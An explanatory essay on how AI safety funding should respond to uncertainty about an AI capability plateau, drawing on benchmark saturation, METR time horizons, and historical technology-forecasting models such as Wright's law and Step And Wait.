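# How safety investment should respond to uncertainty about whether AI capability will plateau

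## What would it mean for AI capability to plateau?

The capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown quickly for years, and nobody knows whether or when that growth will stall. This matters to anyone who funds safety work, which includes research, evaluation, policy and field building meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Much of this work takes years to produce results. A foundation that starts a doctoral programme in 2027 will see its first graduates in the early 2030s, and their value will depend on what AI systems can do by then. The foundation may have started too late if AI keeps improving, while much of its money would have done more good elsewhere if AI stops improving at a fairly harmless level. Funders have to choose before they know which will happen, and the choice is harder because people use the word "plateau" for several quite different futures.

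### Four meanings of "plateau"

An apparent plateau is a stretch in which measured performance stops improving, or improves much more slowly than before, whatever happens later. Someone who looks at such a stretch and says that AI has plateaued could be claiming any of the following:

- Slower growth: AI keeps improving, at a lower rate than before.
- A temporary stall: progress more or less stops, and later resumes.
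- A lasting plateau below the catastrophe level: progress stops for a decade or more while AI is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.
- A lasting plateau above the catastrophe level: progress stops for a decade or more, but AI can already do harm on that scale.

Only a lasting plateau below the level at which AI could cause a catastrophe would remove much of the need for safety work. Some work would still be needed, because weaker systems can make harmful mistakes or help people commit fraud.

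Slower growth mostly delays capabilities. If a dangerous capability is four doublings away on some measure, it arrives in 16 months if the measure doubles every four months, and in four years if it doubles once a year. The extra time is valuable to anyone preparing for the capability, but they still have to prepare.

A temporary stall in AI progress may be less beneficial than it looks. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, the policy researcher Leicht (2024) argued that risk can build up during one. Chips keep getting cheaper during the stall, so researchers can apply far more computing power to the next good idea, and progress can then be very fast. Businesses also keep building AI into their operations, so they can adopt the next generation sooner, with less time to find its faults. Meanwhile, politicians relax, and people who warned of fast progress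 lose credibility. Leicht gives no data on past stalls, and the hardware argument assumes that chips improve regardless of what happens to AI. That assumption is weaker the more AI companies pay for the improvement.

If AI capability reached a lasting plateau above the catastrophe level, safety work would still be needed for as long as the systems were in use. Researchers would at least be working with a fixed level of capability. But risk could keep rising, because the same systems would become cheaper and more people would run them.

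There is no agreed point on any capability scale at which catastrophe becomes possible. Where that point lies depends on defences and on how people deploy the systems, as well as on the models. Two funders can therefore accept the same forecast of where AI capability will plateau and still disagree about whether safety work would be unnecessary at that level.

### Exponential and logistic growth

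Arguments about plateaus often turn on the shape of a curve. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. Logistic growth starts out the same way, but the factor shrinks as the quantity approaches a ceiling, and the result is an S-shaped curve, also known as a sigmoid. If x is the quantity, r its initial growth rate and K the ceiling, the two are:

- exponential: dx/dt = r·x
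- logistic: dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K)

While x is a small fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and the two equations are nearly the same. Growth per year peaks when x reaches half the ceiling, K. After this inflection point, each year adds less than the one before.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each column starts at 1 and would double every period if nothing limited its growth.

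| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

The three columns differ by at most about 6% up to period 6, although one has no ceiling and the ceilings of the other two are a factor of ten apart. By period 14, the exponential column is 17 times the logistic column with the lower ceiling. So although growth must end somewhere, it is very hard to tell where from the early data. Real technologies need not follow either formula. Progress can stop abruptly, or a new method can start a second S-curve where the first one flattens.

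### Measuring AI capability

The commonest measure is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a model scores between 0% and 100%. The fixed range is a problem for anyone looking for a plateau. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a number that reflects how closely the tasks bunch in difficulty, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

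Suppose capability rises by the same amount every year. With suitable values, the formula gives yearly scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.8%. The score rises 76 points between the second year and the fourth, but less than two points in the last year, or about three questions on a test of 200. On a chart of these scores, AI progress would appear to have stalled, even though capability is still rising at the same rate. The score flattens because there are few questions left that the model gets wrong, which researchers call benchmark saturation. If the answer key contains errors, the score flattens even earlier, below 100%.

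AI benchmarks often saturate, meaning that the leading models' scores bunch near the top of what the test allows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise expected from a test of that size. On 29 of the 60, the top scores were so close that the benchmark could barely distinguish the models. That count includes some benchmarks that no model has solved, because the paper's index measures only how closely the scores bunch, not how high they are. The paper separates saturation from stagnation, where the leading models bunch well short of what the test allows. Only stagnation could point to a limit in the models, and it can have other causes.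 The paper gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair on which scores levelled off partly because some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capability on a scale with no built-in maximum. It pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then tests an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success changes with the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against two common misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since models are usually several times faster than people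 on tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the model can do everything a person does in two hours, because the tasks are tidy and self-contained, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project.

Time horizons are also imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480. Data this imprecise would not reveal a 6% gap like the one at period 6 of the table. METR gives a related reason for not fitting logistic curves to its results: small differences in data that cover only the left side of the curve lead to "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

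The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human working times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is mostly good news for anyone trying to detect a slowdown, because that depends more on the growth rate than on the level. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

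Even a correct doubling time needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a steady rate would progress quickly through the short tasks and then seem to slow down.

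Although the scale has no maximum, the task suite limits how high it can measure. The January 2026 suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. By March, the 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model failed so few tasks, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but most of the human times for these are also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

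A composite index gets around saturation by combining many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Older, easier benchmarks separate the weak models, newer, harder ones separate the strong models, and models tested on both link the scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. On the paper's original scale, the best models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. When the paper converts index values into time horizons, the same gain multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, so progress that looks linear on the index looks exponential on METR's chart. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions fix the size of each step, so equal steps need not be equal gains in ability. Whether growth counts as slowing can therefore depend on the scale.

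The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index values predicted on software repair and worse on a test that uses images. The most important split for plateaus is between work that a computer can check and work that calls for judgment. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the results useful, although the best recent models came closer than those of a year earlier. AI could plateau at one kind of work while still improving at the other, so a funder would want to know which kind of work the feared catastrophe requires.

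### Where progress comes from

AI improves through several inputs. Two are training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and data, the text, images and other material it learns from. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute and data. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This is easiest where a program can check the answer. Developers can also give a finished model more computing time when it is used, so that it reasons at length before it answers.

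AI capability can keep improving after one input stalls if another takes over. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress before and after "reasoning" models arrived in 2024. These models combined more reinforcement learning with more computing time at use. On three of the four measures, they started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of the changes because they came within a few months of one another, and the three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Still, a forecast made in early 2024 from training compute and data alone would have missed the acceleration.

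The inputs are linked, though. Training, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all run on the same chips, which investors pay for. Leicht's economic route to a plateau, in which profits disappoint and funding dries up, would therefore constrain all three at once. AI systems have also recently become an input. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Because this input grows with capability and would stop growing if capability stalled, it could speed up progress and then make a halt more abrupt.

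### Safety work and serial work

Safety work includes alignment research (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), testing for dangerous abilities, monitoring systems in use, writing and enforcing rules, and training people to do all of this. Some of this work also has commercial value. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably lowers some risks and improves the product, so companies will often pay for it themselves. Philanthropic or public money adds most where nobody has a commercial reason to spend.

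Decisions about timing should take into account how far money can speed up the work. Running known tests on fifty models instead of five takes more staff and computing power but hardly more time. Other work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another, so more money cannot make it much faster. A researcher needs years to learn the field, an experiment may depend on the result of the previous one, and a new regulator needs a law before it can hire inspectors.

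Most programmes mix the two. If a programme would take T years with one team, and a share s of it is serial, then m teams need about

T·(s + (1 − s)/m)

years. Take an invented programme of six years, half of it serial. Two teams finish in 4.5 years and ten teams in 3.3, and no budget brings it below three. A funder who waits until powerful AI is two years away cannot complete it at any price. For the same reason, a three-year stall is worth more to serial work than to work that a larger budget could have finished anyway. AI tools may shorten some of the serial steps, as they seem to be doing in AI research at Anthropic, but the same tools bring forward the date by which the safety work has to be ready.

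## How regular is technological progress?

AI has a short record, so most of the evidence on how plateaus behave comes from other technologies. Engineers have drawn performance curves since at least 1936, when Theodore Wright published one for aeroplanes. These curves show how one measure of a technology changes over time or with cumulative production, usually the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. The curves are noisy, so some flat stretches are bad luck rather than a sign that something has changed. Statistical models of the curves help to judge how long a flat stretch has to be before it suggests a real change.

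### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two formulas describe most performance curves fairly well:

- Moore's law: cost = c·e^(−m·t)
- Wright's law: cost = a·x^(−w)

Here t is time in years, x is cumulative production (everything made so far), and the other letters are constants that differ between technologies. Under Moore's law, cost falls by the same percentage every year, and m = 0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year. Gordon Moore of Intel's original law described only the number of transistors on a chip. The general formula is named after that law, but it does not depend on whether any of the announcements that the original law had ended were correct.

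Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. Moore's law includes no such explanation because it relates cost only to the date.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(g·t), substituting that into Wright's law gives Moore's law with m = w·g. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.38, which is a 23% price cut per doubling of cumulative production, and g at 0.318. The product, 0.121, matches the yearly fall in price they measured directly.

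### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means that for every past year the data allowed, they fitted each formula to the data before that year, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

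| Formula | Cost depends on | Result in hindcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | cumulative production | best overall |
| Wright, lagged | cumulative production a year earlier | much like Wright |
| Moore | time | close behind Wright, weaker at long horizons |
| Goddard | annual production | worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | cumulative and annual production | poor at long horizons |
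| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | dropped for large, erratic errors |

Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is a sign of overfitting. The choice among the other five formulas mattered little. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas.

Forecast errors grew regularly with the forecast horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error started well above zero and rose linearly by about 0.025 a year. The paper's solar forecast, based on data ending in 2009, put the cost of electricity from home solar systems at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error was therefore a factor of two after eleven years and roughly a factor of five after twenty-one. Errors this regular make the forecasts useful, but the ranges are too wide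 to rule out a long pause.

### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecasting errors ought to be if progress has a steady trend plus random shocks. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) − m + shock(t)

In a random walk, the log cost falls each year by m plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation k, the volatility. After a bad year, progress resumes at the usual rate from a worse starting point, whereas a trend line drawn through the data implies that the technology later catches up.

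Now suppose a forecaster averages the last n yearly changes to estimate m, and extrapolates T years ahead. Two things can go wrong. T new shocks arrive, and since they are independent their variances add up to k²·T. The estimate of m is also off, because it comes from only n noisy changes. Its variance is k²/n, and extrapolating over T years multiplies that by T². The two sources of error are independent, so

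variance of the forecast error = k²·(T + T²/n)

With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100, so the standard error is 10k. Most of that error comes from not knowing the trend. With 33 past changes, the bracket is about 32 and the standard error falls to 5.7k.

The formula also makes it possible to pool technologies, which matters because most of the individual series are far too short to test on their own. Dividing each error by its expected size puts milk and microchips on the same scale, where all errors should follow one known distribution. This is Student's t rather than the normal distribution because the forecaster has to estimate k as well.

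Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They made every forecast they could from six years of data at a time, 6,391 of them at horizons of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce.

To close the gap, Farmer and Lafond let shocks carry over from one year to the next, so that a bad year tends to follow a bad year. This is autocorrelation, and in their version

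shock(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

where the v's are independent. A value of θ = 0.63, which means a correlation of about 0.45 between neighbouring years, matched the errors at nearly all horizons. But they picked that value because it matched. When they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, and simulated data with θ = 0.25 did not reproduce the observed errors. So it is not clear that autocorrelation is really what made the errors so large. Some of the excess may come from changes in the trend itself, since the authors note several clear breaks in their data.

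Two other results point in opposite directions on plateaus. Using more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, reduced forecast errors about as much as it should if each technology has a constant trend. But at long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not significant up to 11 years, and the evidence beyond that comes from fewer technologies, but it is what one would expect if some technologies were slowing down.

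### Plateaus that arise by chance

In the random walk with independent shocks, the total change in log cost over T years is normally distributed with mean −m·T and standard deviation k·√T. The chance of no net improvement over those years is therefore

Φ(−m·√T/k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated m = 0.10 and k = 0.15. The chance of no improvement is then about 25% over one year, 12% over three and 7% over five, with nothing at all wrong with the technology.

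The simple formula leaves out autocorrelation and treats m as known exactly. The table compares it with the fuller version, which uses θ = 0.63 and allows for error in the estimate of m. The percentages are illustrative calculations from Farmer and Lafond's published estimates. As a check, the fuller version gives a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, which matches their published figure.

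| Chance of no net improvement over | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules (m = 0.10, k = 0.15), simple | 25% | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| Solar modules, fuller | 26% | 19% | 14% | 8% |
| DRAM memory chips (m = 0.45, k = 0.38), simple | 12% | 2% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| DRAM memory chips, fuller | 12% | 6% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Transistors (m = 0.50, k = 0.24), simple | 2% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
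| Transistors, fuller | 2% | 0.3% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |

Autocorrelation makes bad years cluster, so chance plateaus last longer. It hardly changes the one-year figures, but for solar it doubles the five-year figure and quadruples the ten-year figure.

A technology's chance of a flat year depends on how volatile its cost is as well as how fast it improves. Transistors and DRAM improved at nearly the same rate, yet DRAM was six times as likely to have a flat year because its cost was more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, volatility (k) rose with the rate of improvement (m), roughly as k = 0.02 + 0.76·m. On that line, a technology improving by 0.05 a year has a 19% chance of a flat year, and one improving by 0.50 still has an 11% chance. Solar is more volatile than most. The simple formula gives it a 12% chance of three flat years, compared with about 4% for a technology on the line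 that improves at the same rate.

For most purposes these figures understate how common apparent plateaus are. They cover only periods with no improvement at all, but a sharp slowdown also counts as an apparent plateau. With the solar numbers, the chance of improving at less than half the usual rate over three years is 28%. The figures are also for a period chosen in advance, whereas people usually notice a flat period first and ask about it afterwards. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one of the ten successive three-year periods shows no improvement is about 73%.

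Ho and colleagues convert their index into AI time horizons that grow about 7.6-fold a year, which is a drift of about 2, four times that of transistors. If AI progress were as steady relative to its speed as the fall in transistor costs, chance would produce a flat year only 2% of the time, and one such year would be strong evidence of a real change. If it were as erratic as the cost of DNA sequencing (m = 0.84, k = 0.83), the figure would be 16%. The AI series is still too short to tell which is closer, and both comparisons are imperfect because time horizons are not costs.

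The drift in this model never changes, so every plateau is temporary. A high chance of three flat years shows that such a stretch is weak evidence of a lasting plateau, but the model cannot be used to estimate how often lasting plateaus occur. It also assumes that progress is even from year to year apart from noise, while in other models, such as Step And Wait, progress comes in jumps.

### What happens when production slows

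Moore's and Wright's laws give different forecasts when production stops growing exponentially. This may be the more important case for AI, because the growth of computing power depends on investors.

In hindcasts for 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law beat Moore's only slightly, even though the Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, which should in principle have given them an advantage. For this test they rewrote Wright's law as a random walk too, so that each year's change in log cost depends on that year's change in log cumulative production plus a shock.

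They also explained that this happens because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out booms and slumps. If annual production grows by about 10% a year with random ups and downs, the growth of the cumulative total is less than a quarter as volatile as the growth of production. The total therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, so a forecast based on it is almost the same as one based on time.

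The near-tie therefore shows little about what would happen if production levelled off. In the solar figures, cumulative production grew at 0.318 a year, doubling every 2.2 years. Had annual production suddenly stopped growing, the next three doublings would have taken about three, six and nearly thirteen years. Over the first nine or so years, the price would have fallen by 41% under Wright's law, compared with 68% under Moore's law, which also has the price continuing to fall at the same pace afterwards. So Wright's law allows something very like a lasting plateau without any technical limit, because each doubling of cumulative production would take twice as long as the last.

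*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of American military production in the Second World War, when the government raised output for reasons unrelated to cost. In that study, growing experience and a general time trend each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. The paper also cites work in which technologies kept improving exponentially even though the number of patents, a rough measure of research effort, did not grow exponentially. This is evidence against the idea that progress must slow as soon as effort stops accelerating.

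A decade of this research has not settled which forecasting method to use. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews the Oxford group's time-series models and concludes with a research agenda. The group's newest paper, Baumgärtner and Farmer's *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), calls the choice of method "an open question" for the period after solar and wind stop growing exponentially. Their exponential growth has to end fairly soon, because at current rates the two would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. The paper forecasts that solar electricity in 2050 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's. For solar, at least, the two methods differ by less than the uncertainty in either forecast.

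Wind power shows another way progress can plateau. Baumgärtner and Farmer split its cost into parts and found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the rest of the investment, such as other equipment, installation and permits, had not become cheaper. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a growing share of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and approach a floor of about $35. Extrapolating the total cost alone would miss this floor, which shows up only in the components. The forecast assumes that the other costs will still not fall, which is itself an extrapolation.

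### Limits of the data

All of these results come from technologies that people considered worth tracking. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, and few abandoned technologies leave such a record. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample probably has a "strong sample bias" because it consists of examples from the literature. Databases like these tend to omit technologies that stalled early and never recovered.

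Farmer and Lafond's selection made this worse. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for lack of significant improvement, and they judged improvement on each whole series, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled could therefore drop out before the test began. Some of the excluded technologies are commodities, such as crude oil and maize, and others had short or noisy records that could hide real progress. But one is nuclear electricity, whose cost roughly doubled or tripled over the period. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) calls this negative learning, meaning that costs rose as the world built more reactors. The hindcasts show that technologies with a record of improvement tend to keep improving, but not what share of all technologies improve.

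The data also measure cost far more often than capability, and a product can become cheaper every year without doing anything new. For safety, what AI can do matters at least as much as what it costs. Changes in quality also make costs hard to compare over time, since a modern television is hardly the same product as one from the 1950s.

The evidence is thinnest for software. According to Singh and colleagues, direct measurements of improvement exist for just over 30 fields of technology, which cover less than 15% of American patents, and almost nobody has made them for software. They therefore estimated improvement rates for 1,757 fields from how central each field's patents are in the citation network. The estimates ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for one kind of network software, and most of the fastest fields were software. This suggests that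 fast progress in AI is not unusual. But the method gives each field a single constant rate, so it cannot detect a plateau. INET Oxford, the institute where much of this work took place, has started a programme to collect data on how AI spreads and how its capabilities improve.

Singh and colleagues dispute the view that every technology follows an S-curve. In their reading of the literature, progress usually levels off for one firm's product or one component, while the best performance available anywhere keeps rising. Short stretches of a noisy exponential can also look like S-curves, as the chance plateaus above suggest. Even so, an exponential trend may hold for only a few decades. Nagy and colleagues point out that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so progress can also exceed an exponential trend.

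Many series stop too early to show what eventually happened. Most of the chemical data, a large part of the sample, come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the industry's main raw material.

Data on adoption, meaning how widely people use a technology, do follow technologies to maturity. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 cases, from canals to mobile phones, and found S-curves of remarkably similar shape. Its forecasts were typically right to within a factor of two, even when made at 5% of final adoption. However, the paper included only complete S-curves, so adoption of every technology in it had already levelled off. Adoption can also level off while performance keeps improving. Phones, for example, can keep getting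 better after everyone who wants one has one.

In his doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated S-curves with known ceilings and fitted them by standard methods, using only the early part of each curve. The estimated ceilings varied widely and were too low on average, a bias that could persist even with 30% of the curve in view. Anyone who fits an S-curve to unfinished growth, in AI or anything else, should therefore expect the estimated plateau to be too low.

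## How often does an apparent plateau last?

Flat stretches are common even in healthy technologies, and some arise purely by chance. Few researchers have followed a set of them to find out how often they last, and most of those who have were writing for company managers. When a technology stops improving, managers, much like funders, can wait for it to recover or move their money elsewhere.

### The S-curve doctrine

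The standard advice comes from Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms put into it, rather than against time, and described an S-curve that starts slowly because researchers are still finding out what fails. On this view, if performance flattens after fast growth, the plateau is lasting, and further progress has to come from a replacement technology. Foster advised managers to notice the flattening early and switch before a competitor does.

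The advice is sometimes right. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of computer monitors, where liquid crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in 1996. Sony kept investing in tubes, which regained the lead for a few years and then lost it for good in 2001. By 2006, Sony needed a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid crystal monitors. But a manager who declared tubes finished in 1996 would have seemed wrong for several years, and managers can't tell in advance from Foster's curve which flattening is final.

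Clayton Christensen examined the doctrine using the history of disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Individual components followed S-curves, but they flattened at different points in different firms, so the flattening did not reflect an industry-wide limit. Some firms got far more out of an old component than others did, and the firms that switched most aggressively to new components gained no strategic advantage. Christensen also pointed out that engineers who expect a technology to mature can cause it to stop improving, because they may stop working on it.

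One AI company's models might stop improving while a rival's continue, so a plateau at a single company is weak evidence that the whole field has plateaued. If investors decided that AI had plateaued, they would cut spending, which could cause a real plateau.

### Steps and waits

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis traced the performance of 14 technologies in four markets. Performance moved in steps rather than along a single S-curve, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp rises. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps. Anyone applying Foster's rule during that time would have abandoned them, but after almost 20 years they improved substantially and regained the lead.

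Sood, Tellis and two statisticians then built a forecasting model around this pattern, which they called Step And Wait. They collected data on 26 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They excluded one technology that had only one observation, which left 25 technologies and 804 technology-years of data. For each year, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, using the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. Any improvement, however small, counts as a step, and the time between steps is a wait.

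One submodel forecasts the size of the next step and the other forecasts the wait before it. Both combine a technology's own history with that of the other technologies. Without explanatory variables, the forecast of the next wait simplifies to

expected wait = (n·A + w·M)/(n + w)

where A is the average of the technology's n past waits, M is the typical wait across all technologies, and w sets how much weight M gets. Suppose a technology has had four waits averaging two years, the typical wait is five years, and w is 2. The expected wait is (8 + 10)/6, or three years. A brand-new technology has no past waits, so its forecast is simply M. The full model then lengthens or shortens the wait according to variables such as the number of competing technologies.

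To test the model, Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and forecast them from the earlier years. They compared the results with those of several rival models, including the exponential curve, the logistic curve and two other S-shaped curves, the Bass model (from research on how new products spread) and the Gompertz curve (from the study of mortality). To keep the comparison fair, they fitted these rivals to all the technologies at once and started every forecast from the last known value. The errors below are medians across the technologies on a logarithmic scale, where 0.2 is an error of about a fifth.

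| Model | Assumed path | Error without explanatory variables | Error with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | steps and waits | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | flat | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | steady growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The "no change" forecast, which assumes that every technology's performance stays the same for five years, did surprisingly well and beat all four smooth curves. For 2005 and 2006, the median error of Step And Wait was zero, which suggests that at least half of the technologies had not improved by then. When Sood and colleagues measured errors as a percentage of the performance level, Step And Wait did about as well as "no change", with errors of 5% without explanatory variables and 7% with them, compared with 6% for "no change".

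"No change" is still not a safe forecast, because the median hides the technologies that jumped. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs), for example, improved so much that every model with a reported result was wrong by at least a factor of three. The median result also seems to conflict with the hindcasts of Nagy and colleagues, in which a steady exponential trend did nearly as well as any other model. Much of the difference probably comes from what the two groups measured. A producer can cut its costs a little every year, but the best performance on the market changes only when someone launches a better product.

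The model's predicted average wait ranges from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.7 years for incandescent lamps, with a median of 4.5 years. Four of the 25 technologies average ten years or more, three of them kinds of lighting. Waits were shorter for technologies introduced more recently and for those that had already taken many steps. They were longer where more technologies competed in the same market, perhaps because rivals split the available money and researchers. Sood and colleagues also list late entry into a market as shortening waits, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

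Other things being equal, technologies with longer past waits took larger steps, which fits Leicht's argument that a stall in AI would store up rapid progress. The evidence is weak, however, because in the raw comparison across technologies, longer waits went with smaller steps (a correlation of −0.32).

Step And Wait has several limitations as evidence of how often plateaus last. Many of its waits are ordinary product cycles. If a printer company launches a new model every three years, the data show a three-year wait even if its engineers made progress every month. But an improvement of 1% ends a wait, although most people would still call the technology stagnant. The data don't include research spending, so the model cannot distinguish a technology that was hard to improve from one that nobody was trying to improve. The model also assumes that another step will always come, because its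 gamma distribution allows very long waits but gives no probability to one that never ends.

### Waves of chips and patents

The density of transistors on computer chips has grown in bursts separated by short pauses. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, recorded the densest chip each year from 1959 to 2013, using early data from Fairchild and later data from Intel. They measured transistors per square millimetre because a larger chip can hold more transistors without being denser. They identified six waves of growth. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

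During any of those pauses, an observer could have concluded that miniaturisation was over. All five pauses ended, and none can have lasted ten years, because the midpoints of successive waves were at most 11 years apart and the waves themselves took up much of that time. The six-wave model fits better than steady exponential growth, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the procedure for finding the waves favoured flat periods, so some of the plateaus may be noise. Christensen's warning also applies, because nearly all the data come from Intel and other chipmakers may have advanced while it paused.

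*The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation* (Andersen, 1999) used patents to cover many more technologies. Andersen sorted American patents from 1890 to 1990 into 56 groups, such as aircraft and semiconductors, and calculated a stock of patents for each group, in which each patent's weight fell evenly to zero over 30 years. A growth period ended when the stock fell for two years in a row. She found 172 growth periods between 1920 and 1990. Of the 140 long enough to test, 106 fitted a logistic curve, which she took as confirmation that technologies follow S-curves.

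That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Andersen's method made an S-shape likely from the start. A stock that accumulates over 30 years is very smooth, and Andersen measured each period from a low point to a high point, so growth had to be slow at both ends.

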